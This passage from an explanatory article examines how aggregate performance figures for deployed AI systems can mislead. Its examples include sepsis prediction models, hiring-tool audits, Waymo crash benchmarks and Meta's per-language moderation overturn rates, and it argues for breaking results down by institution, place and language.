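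Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average AUC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average, not the range a new customer should expect, and five of the eleven results lie outside it. A rough calculation from the spread of the eleven gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.80 for the next hospital, or anything from useless to fairly good. Even that may be too narrow, since the results come from only two health systems.

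A hospital also has to choose a threshold, and the same threshold can perform very differently from one place to another. Another Epic model estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. Patel and colleagues report that at a threshold of 45, its recall was 63% among patients with advanced cancer and 23% among older adults in general. If a vendor recommends 45 to every customer, one that treats advanced cancer will miss about a third of the deaths, and one that treats older adults in general will miss more than three-quarters.

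### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Responding to the review by Patel and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson told journalist Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that Epic already advises customers to validate models locally. That is a fair objection to judging Epic's current product by the 0.65 figure. As of August 2025, though, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

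Those counts come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The new version did better than the old one at all four. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

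| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Precision | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Even after local tuning, a score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients, so a larger share of its alerts were false alarms. Over the whole hospital stay, counting every score instead of every encounter lowered Emory's AUC to 0.76 and Oregon's only to 0.79, which put Oregon ahead.

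The last column shows cases left out of the calculation. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded first-hour scores for patients whose blood count was not yet back, and excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting those people as missed lowers recall from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. An early warning might not have helped people who were already septic on arrival, but a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis patients the model will flag needs the lower figure.

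Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop on the ward. At Emory, whose figure combines six hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. If they are right, it matters more to report performance by kind of case than by hospital.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a system in New England, without showing staff the scores. Over 198,494 encounters its AUC was 0.89, with little variation by type of hospital (0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two small rural ones). The AUC varied much more with the patient's route through the hospital. It was 0.92 for people who left the emergency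 department without being admitted and 0.75 for people admitted from it, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall AUC is higher than the figure for admitted patients partly because it also compares very sick inpatients with people who went home, the problem with pooled AUCs described earlier. A report that broke results down only by type of hospital would have hidden the weaker performance among admitted patients.

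In their study, the AUC also depended heavily on how sepsis was defined. For the same patients and scores, it was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst systems in the four-system study. Figures from two hospitals are comparable only if both used the same definition.

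A hospital's average can hide a drop in accuracy for one group of its patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models for intensive care on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one of the hospitals they tested, the extra data raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, whichever hospital it came from, but almost always lowered accuracy for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other".

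### How many hospitals check for themselves

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of American hospitals. Among those that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 71% had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to run these evaluations, so the hospitals that differ most from a vendor's test sites may also be the least likely to find out whether a model works well on their own patients.

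The share of hospitals that evaluated most or all of their predictive models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that did so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Comparing figures based on different measures can make these increases look larger. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported from the 2023 survey that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias, compared with 82% and 74% in 2024. The MedTech Dive figures probably count only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models, since Chang and colleagues put the 2023 shares for that group at 63% and 44%.

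The survey reports results by hospital, so a hospital that tested its billing model but never tested its sepsis model still counts among the 82%. One person answered for each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had evaluated accuracy. AI use keeps spreading. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Of those with predictive models, 74% got at least some from the company that supplies their record system.

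### Hiring tools and pooled audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that only give scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

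The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. Readers usually apply the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It's a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law.

Under the city's rules, an auditor may combine data from several employers. An employer can rely on such an audit if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool. Allowing this for new users makes sense because they have no results to offer. It is more troublesome for existing users, because an employer with plenty of its own data can publish a ratio that mostly reflects other companies' applicants.

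Suppose two employers use the same tool. The numbers are invented.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.59 |

At each employer, women's impact ratio is below the four-fifths threshold. In the pooled audit, women do far better than men, whose impact ratio is 0.63. This is Simpson's paradox again, since most of the women applied to the employer that accepts most applicants. Both employers could publish the pooled figures, and a woman who applied to either would wrongly conclude that women had the advantage there.

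An auditor can pool the data without this error by calculating how many women each employer would have selected at its own rate for men. Employer A would have selected 320 and employer B 20, for a total of 340. They actually selected 255, a ratio of 0.75. Auditors could publish that ratio with a row for each employer beneath it. An employer's row can mislead in the same way if it combines jobs with very different selection rates, as Berkeley's admissions figures did when they combined departments.

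### Connecticut v. Teal

American courts have dealt with a related defence, in which an employer points to a good overall result to excuse a bad result at one stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test to be considered further. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), so the ratio of the pass rates was 0.68. The agency then promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the white ones. Over the whole process, it promoted 23% of Black candidates and 14% of white candidates.

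The agency argued that this "bottom line" answered the complaint. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the law against employment discrimination protects individuals, so fair treatment of the group as a whole did not defeat the claims of the Black candidates whom the test had excluded. In dissent, Justice Lewis Powell replied that the claim itself rested on group statistics, and that it made little sense to use them for one stage and ignore them for the whole process.

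*Teal* concerned stages within one employer's process, so it does not decide when an auditor may pool data from several employers. Its reasoning is still relevant, because a woman rejected by one employer gains nothing when other companies hire women. Local Law 144 follows *Teal* in one respect, since the audit examines the tool and not just the final list of hires, but pooling can hide the tool's effect at a particular employer.

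### Counting the employers that report

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. These counts don't give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to count. When an employer has no audit online, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

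In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants seldom know that software contributed to their rejection, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law.

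### People whom every system fails

Even if every employer and hospital published its own figures, readers would not know whether the same people kept appearing among the failures. Suppose three employers' tools each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, all three tools reject about one applicant. If the tools all misjudge the same people, they all reject the same 100 applicants, who may find no job at all. Each employer reports 10% in both situations. A pooled audit would not reveal the difference either, because it counts one person's three applications as three separate cases.

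Toups and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, using records of how competing commercial services had classified the same text, images and speech in 11 datasets. They counted how many services got each item wrong. Items that every service got wrong and items that every service got right were both more common than they would be if the services' errors were independent. The pattern mostly persisted when individual services improved, because the improvements seldom reached the items that every service got wrong. A company can therefore truthfully report progress even when its system is no better for the people whom every system fails.

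Toups and colleagues tested how much of the overlap in the models' failures occurs because some items are hard. Disagreement among the people who labelled the data explained only part of it. In a second study, of skin images, two dermatologists' errors also predicted some of the models' shared failures, but the models' joint results differed by skin colour in a way that the dermatologists' did not. Other researchers have suggested that systems fail together because their makers use the same training data, designs or components. Toups and colleagues discuss this explanation but do not establish it.

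Their method sends the same items to every system, so it doesn't require linking anyone's records. An auditor could do the same with a set of job applications. This shows where systems would fail together, but not how many real people apply to several employers that use them. To find that out, institutions would have to match their records through a shared identifier, or through names and dates of birth, and agree on a period and a definition of failure. They would also need a legal basis for sharing the data and a body that both sides trust to hold the key. That body could publish only how many people the systems had failed once, twice or every time.

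Defining failure may be harder than matching names. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, at least by some definition, but an employer rarely learns whether someone it rejected would have done the job well. Linked hiring records could reliably show how many people every employer rejected, but not how many every employer was wrong to reject.

### What institutions say against separate figures

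Institutions object that their samples are too small. The two rural hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, which gave an estimated AUC between 0.86 and 0.92. Under the surveillance definition there were only 31 cases, and the range was 0.82 to 0.94. Those ranges are wide, but narrow enough to rule out the near-chance performance that Lyons and colleagues found at their two worst hospitals. A clinic with five cases could not rule that out, and would need to report over a longer period.

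Hospitals with sicker patients also fear league tables, and the nine-hospital results support that fear. Ranking those hospitals by AUC would have put the two with the most sepsis at the bottom. Researchers who compare death rates have long adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival. *Development and Validation of the Hospital Medicine Safety Sepsis Initiative Mortality Model* does this for 17,514 sepsis stays at 66 hospitals, using patients' physical condition, demographics and earlier health. An adjusted figure is fairer to the hospital's staff, but it doesn't help a patient at hospital A, where the sepsis model barely beat guessing, whatever the reason. A report needs the unadjusted figure to show whether the model works there and the adjusted one to judge whether the hospital is using it badly.

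The last objection is that vendor contracts forbid disclosure. Since the 1980s, some database licences have included DeWitt clauses, which bar customers from publishing speed tests and are named after a computer scientist whose results displeased Oracle. Vendors can also keep their own figures out of public view. Epic's descriptions of its models are available only to customers with a login, and Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting as their source for Epic's internal results on the revised version. In American health care, however, a 2020 federal rule generally stops developers of certified record systems from restricting what customers say about their experience of the software. Michigan, Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth published their results for Epic's revised model under their own names.

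## Reporting by place

A place usually lacks the clear boundaries that a hospital or an employer already has, so a company that reports by location must choose between countries, cities, postcodes and grid squares, and decide where the edges run. Those choices can make the same failures look concentrated or evenly spread. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

### How a cluster disappears

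Suppose a city uses an AI system to send residents' repair requests to the right department. The map below divides the city into 16 squares with 100 requests each and shows how many the system misdirected in each square. The numbers are invented.

| | West | Centre-west | Centre-east | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre-north | 2 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Centre-south | 2 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
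| South | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The system misdirects 20% of requests from the four central squares and 2% of the rest. If the city reports by quarter instead (north-west, north-east, south-west and south-east), each quarter contains one central square and three others. Every quarter then has 26 misdirected requests out of 400, or 6.5%, which is also the rate for the whole city. A reader would conclude that the system works equally well everywhere.

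The position of the boundaries matters as well as the size of the areas. If the city drew three strips running north to south, with the two central columns combined in the middle strip, the strips would show 2%, 11% and 2%. Three strips are no finer than four quarters, but they show that something is wrong in the middle.

In very small areas, chance can again distort the rates. If the city split each square into ten blocks with ten requests each, a single failure would give a block a rate of 10%. About 22 of the 120 blocks outside the centre would have at least one failure, and about four of the 40 blocks in the centre would have none. It's safer to check whether the pattern holds under several sets of boundaries. Outsiders can do this only if the city publishes counts for small areas, which they can then merge in different ways.

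### What regions can't show about people

Even a carefully drawn map describes areas, not the people in them. Inferring what individuals are like from data about their area, as in the earlier example of immigrants and literacy, is the ecological fallacy. It's an easy mistake to make with a deployment report, because companies often know where their users are but little else about them.

Suppose an AI voice assistant answers a city's helpline, and the city reports the share of calls the assistant fails to resolve in two districts. These numbers are invented too.

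| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Callers over 65 | 20% | 60% |
| All calls that fail | 3% | 9% |
| Failures among callers over 65 | 2% | 7% |
| Failures among younger callers | 3.25% | 12% |

The assistant fails older callers less often than younger ones in both districts, though a reader who saw only the first two rows might think it struggles with older voices. Those rows can't settle the question, because 60% of Southside's callers are over 65, and its overall failure rate of 9% is compatible with any rate from 0% to 15% among them.

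### Waymo's results by city

Driverless taxis are the best-documented example of an AI system with reporting by place from its operator. Alphabet's Waymo publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in each area it serves. By June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the number of vehicles involved in injury crashes per million miles.

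| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo does much better than the human benchmark in every city. But the benchmark varies far more from city to city than Waymo's rate does, so the percentage improvement in each city depends heavily on the benchmark. Atlanta, for example, has Waymo's second-highest crash rate but also its second-largest improvement over human drivers.

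San Francisco also strongly affects the total. It accounts for 30% of the miles but, by the table's figures, 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

The results also differ by type of crash. At human rates, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, from an expected 169 to 88, so they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 17% of the human benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, points out that a type whose rate falls by more than the total also falls as a share of crashes. Front-to-rear crashes fell by less than the total, so their share rose, and a reader who saw only the shares might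 wrongly think that Waymo's cars were unusually prone to them.

### Making the human benchmark comparable

Waymo compares its own crashes, taken from the reports that federal rules require, with human drivers' crashes, taken from state police records. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, which avoids the mixture of road types that distorted Tesla's comparison.

A comparison with human drivers also has to count the same thing on both sides. Waymo notes that American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company knows how often each of its vehicles crashes, so the right comparison is the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the rate of crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate.

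Many crashes involving human drivers never reach police records. Waymo corrects the human injury-crash rate using a national estimate that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may differ between localities. Part of the difference between two cities' results could therefore reflect how often people call the police.

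The hardest part is matching where the cars drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, found that Waymo's driving was concentrated in commercial districts and on routes between dense areas, while people did more of theirs in residential neighbourhoods. The researchers, all Waymo employees, divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated

B = Σ mₛhₛ / Σ mₛ

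Here hₛ is the human crash rate in cell s, mₛ is the number of miles Waymo drove there, and B estimates how often human drivers would have crashed if they had spread their miles across the county as Waymo did. B is a standardised rate weighted by Waymo's miles in each cell, and it is "dynamic" because those weights change as the service expands.

The match is by cell, not by street. Compared with the ordinary county figure, it changed the human benchmark as follows:

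| Type of crash | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | +38% | +14% | +21% |
| Any injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| Airbag deployed | +32% | +12% | +24% |
| Serious injury or death | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Death | +10% | +16% | −7% |

Most of these changes favour Waymo because they raise the human rate, but Waymo would still have an advantage without them. Removing the adjustment from the 2026 injury figures would reduce the improvement from 90% to about 86% in San Francisco and from 65% to about 54% in Los Angeles. This is only a rough check, since the adjustments date from 2024 and Waymo's routes have changed.

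An unadjusted benchmark can also err in the other direction. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in and around the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes. Chen and colleagues found that matching by location lowered the human benchmark at that stage, then raised it as the cars moved into the busier north-east. A fixed county benchmark would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

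Time of day matters too. In San Francisco, 40.5% of Waymo's miles fell between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% of human miles in a 2016 estimate. Adjusting for time alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. The researchers could not combine the adjustments for time and place, because the mileage data for each road are annual averages. Waymo's published benchmarks still adjust only for place.

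Chen and colleagues would have preferred smaller cells, but police reports often give imprecise crash locations and the mileage data leave out many local roads. They warn that coarser cells risk "washing out" the effect, as the quarters of the invented city did. Even within a cell of 1.27 square kilometres, a dangerous avenue and a quiet side street share one crash rate.

### One city with three benchmarks

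An independent study shows how much results can vary by area. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below the human rate. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco.

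Waymo's own figures show a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco than anywhere else. Teoh and colleagues' result differs partly because their human benchmark covered the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo was operating mainly in San Francisco itself. Their human rate was 2.40 crashes per million miles. Chen and colleagues calculated a rate of 5.86 for San Francisco County, or 8.08 after matching by location. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.56 for Waymo, which would be a reduction of 35%, 73% or 81% against the three benchmarks, respectively.

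The boundary doesn't account for all of that difference, because the two studies used different years and only Chen and colleagues restricted the human data to passenger vehicles. Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as easy to define and representative of where people drive. It suits a quick regional comparison, but finding out whether a human driver would have crashed less on the same trips requires the matched benchmark.

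*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) raises a similar objection to an earlier benchmark for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The researchers who developed the benchmark had a crash rate they trusted for a small area, but used a different, higher rate for the whole city.

The overall 68% reduction in the IIHS study also weights cities differently for Waymo and human drivers. Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of human miles. Applying Waymo's mix of cities to the human rates gives a reduction of 67%, so the mismatch hardly matters here.

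Waymo's competitors publish much less data that outsiders can check. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also describes the lack of a common standard for safety claims.

### Outcomes too rare for a city figure

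In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate. That result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles; human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

Waymo has since driven enough in Austin to judge injury crashes there, but serious crashes are still too rare to judge in some cities. Across all areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58, which is strong evidence of an overall reduction. It also lists a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it had no such crashes. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers there, they would have had about a 15% chance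 of recording zero.

Some types of crash are too rare to judge even with all the cities combined. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected at human rates, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo doesn't yet report them separately. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in about 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, slightly worse than the national rate of one death per 80 million miles or so, but at the national rate there was nearly an even chance of two or more deaths over that distance. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because one of the Waymo crashes involved seven cars and would count seven times in a rate per vehicle but once in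 a rate per death.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that a clear comparison of deaths would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agreed that the company had not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. It will probably be years before any single city has enough miles.

### Criticism from outside and Waymo's answers

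Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that the comparison was "not apples to apples", because Waymo had driven mostly on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo responds that its benchmark excludes freeways and is matched to where its cars drive, cell by cell. This addresses much of the objection, but perhaps not all of it. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Matching by cell should narrow that gap, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to measure what remains.

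Koopman objected that many of the cars are empty. Waymo drives around half of its California miles without passengers, so fewer people can be hurt. Teoh and colleagues agree that this partly explains the low injury rate. Of the 31 empty Waymo cars in their crash sample, 81% were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of the 33 occupied ones. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the improvement.

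Liu also complained that outsiders lacked the raw data. Waymo disputes this, and its site offers a list of individual crashes, along with human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles for each cell. Critics can therefore redraw the areas and recalculate the benchmark, which they can't do with most deployment reports. But they can't use the data to run the controlled experiments Liu wanted, in which researchers would set the weather and road conditions.

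The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a rebuttal of Zipper's article, cites reductions of roughly 80% to 90% across many measures of harm. The evidence on injuries supports that claim in the places where Waymo operates. It doesn't show how the cars would perform in a city with heavy snow, because none of Waymo's current cities has it.

### When place stands in for something else

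Reporting results by place can reveal failures outside transport too. In 2019 Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested commercial image-recognition services on photographs of household items from homes around the world. The services were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on items from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. An average over the whole collection would have hidden that gap. These figures describe the 2019 services, which have since changed.

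The country itself doesn't cause such an error, however. Income, for example, affects whether a family buys bar soap or a pump bottle. The photographs were labeled with household income, and accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. The larger gap between countries suggests that country reflects more than income, but the two comparisons cover different homes. Comparing rich and poor homes within the same country would be a better test.

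Place is a poor stand-in when the attribute that matters varies widely within each area. Platform reports that give figures by country instead of language can't show how a moderation system handles Dutch and French in Belgium. Place is also a poor guide to income, since poor people also live in rich districts. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) studied ways to choose recipients for emergency cash payments in Togo. They estimated that a model based on mobile phone records would wrongly exclude 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered.

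To test whether place is standing in for something else, a company can break the results down by both at once. Suppose the helpline's operator records the quality of each caller's connection:

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Calls on a weak connection | 10% | 70% |
| Failures on a good connection | 2% | 2% |
| Failures on a weak connection | 12% | 12% |

These rates produce the 3% and 9% in the earlier table. Among callers with similar connections, the two districts have the same failure rate, so retraining the assistant on Southside accents would probably achieve little. The district figures also understate the failure rate for some callers. A Northside caller with a weak connection has a 12% failure rate, four times the district's average.

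If the gap between districts had remained among callers with equally good connections, the operator would have had to look for another cause, such as accent or the kind of help people wanted. An experiment can give a clearer answer than records alone. The operator could play the same recorded calls to the assistant at different connection qualities, then keep the quality fixed and vary the accent. A company that doesn't hold the relevant attribute can ask a random sample of users in each area for it. This is cheaper than collecting it from everyone and keeps most users' details out of the company's files.

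## Reporting by language: what platforms' European reports show

Location is a poor proxy for some attributes, including language. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report on language directly, so their European reports are a rare public source of information on how deployed AI systems perform in different languages.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the Act requires online services, except small firms, to report on how they moderate content. Their reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break these indicators down by the EU's 24 official languages and state how many moderators they have for each language.

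At first each company chose its own indicator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates for data from 1 July 2025. The largest platforms published the first reports in this format in early 2026. A company must now report the accuracy, precision and recall of its automated removals separately for each type of moderation system.

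The templates also specify how to count an item that mixes languages. For example, a company counts a German video with English subtitles as German if the speech is the offending part, and as English if the subtitles are. It counts the video under both languages if both parts offend equally, and under neither if only the pictures offend.

So the overall figure is not a weighted average of the language figures. A filter that wrongly removed thousands of photos without text would lower overall precision without changing the figure for any language. Posts in Arabic, Turkish or Catalan also have no row, because these are not official EU languages.

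### Meta's overturn rates

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published on 29 August, covers January to June 2025, just before the templates took effect. Meta used the overturn rate for automated removals as its indicator, counting reversals up to the end of July, and the headline figure was 4.1%. The table gives the rates by language, from highest to lowest, with the number of reviewers Meta listed for each.

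| Language | Overturn rate | Reviewers | Language | Overturn rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 | Latvian | 10.2% | 3 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 | Slovak | 9.8% | 69 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 | Polish | 9.7% | 135 |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 111 | Swedish | 9.7% | 63 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 | Greek | 9.1% | 42 |
| Czech | 16.6% | 87 | Lithuanian | 8.0% | 11 |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | 2,154 | Bulgarian | 6.9% | 60 |
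| Danish | 16.2% | 23 | Croatian | 6.8% | 56 |
| French | 15.7% | 606 | Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Hungarian | 14.3% | 56 | Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Finnish | 13.3% | 22 | Romanian | 6.0% | 84 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 | Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

The headline figure is lower than every rate in the table, so it can't be their average. It combines Facebook and Instagram, while the language rates cover only organic content on Facebook, meaning user posts rather than ads.

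Adding Instagram is not enough to explain the gap. Automated systems removed 19.3 million pieces of organic content on Facebook in those six months and 12.3 million on Instagram, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). If Meta reversed 4.1% of these 31.7 million removals and every reversal was on Facebook, Facebook's rate would still be 6.7%, which is lower than the rate for 20 of the 24 languages.

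The headline figure therefore probably includes many removals that the language table leaves out and that Meta seldom reversed. These may include ads and items with no identifiable language. Spam, for example, made up 56% of Facebook's automated removals of organic content, and Meta restored only about one item after a complaint for every 100 pieces of spam it removed. Whatever the explanation, the 4.1% would badly mislead someone who posts in Italian.

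### Why a low overturn rate may mean few appeals

The overturn rate is also a poor measure of how often the system is wrong. If Meta reversed removals only after successful appeals, and never restored a post that it was right to remove, the rate would be

overturn rate = share of removals that are wrong × share of those that users appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Two invented languages show what this can do:

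| | Removals that are wrong | Wrong removals appealed | Appeals that succeed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 30% | 20% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Language B | 10% | 80% | 90% | 7.2% |

The system makes three times as many mistakes in language A, but A has the lower overturn rate. Meta acknowledges that some restored posts had not been removed by mistake and that some posts removed by mistake are never restored. It calls the rate only a rough indicator of accuracy.

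Appeals do vary this much between platforms. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), from the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, analyses eight social media platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok received 14,093 complaints a month per million EU users and Snapchat 219. Users won at least partly in 69% of complaints at LinkedIn, 30% at Facebook and 6% at X, where three-quarters of complaints never reached a decision. The centre points out that few complaints can mean that moderation is fair, but can also mean that users don't know the platform has acted against their post or find the procedure confusing. Few complaints in one of a platform's languages could have the same explanations.

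In Meta's table, languages with more reviewers tend to have higher overturn rates. The rank correlation is about 0.5, or about 0.7 without Maltese, which has few reviewers and a high overturn rate. If a shortage of reviewers were the main cause of high overturn rates, we would expect the opposite pattern. Perhaps Meta corrects more mistakes where it has more people who can recognise them. It may also use more aggressive filters in the larger languages, or speakers of those languages may appeal more often. The table isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

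Nor does it separate language from type of content. In Facebook's figures for all EU languages together, complaints led Meta to restore about 1 item for every 100 it removed as spam and 13 for every 100 it removed as fraud. (These figures include removals by people, and some restored items date from earlier periods.) Suppose 80% of removals in one language are spam and 20% are fraud, and in another language the shares are reversed. Even if each type of content had the same overturn rate in both languages, the overall rate would be about 3% in the first language and about 10% in the second. To rule out this explanation for a difference between languages, a reader would need the rates for each type of content within each language.

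The missing counts matter most for the small languages. Meta doesn't say how many Maltese removals there were, and a rate of 24.7% could come from reversing 20 of 81 removals or 20,000 of 81,000. If there were only 81, the true Maltese rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 35%.

Finally, the overturn rate covers only posts that the system removed. If a filter missed every piece of hate speech in Estonian, the overturn rate would not show it.

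### How many moderators each language has

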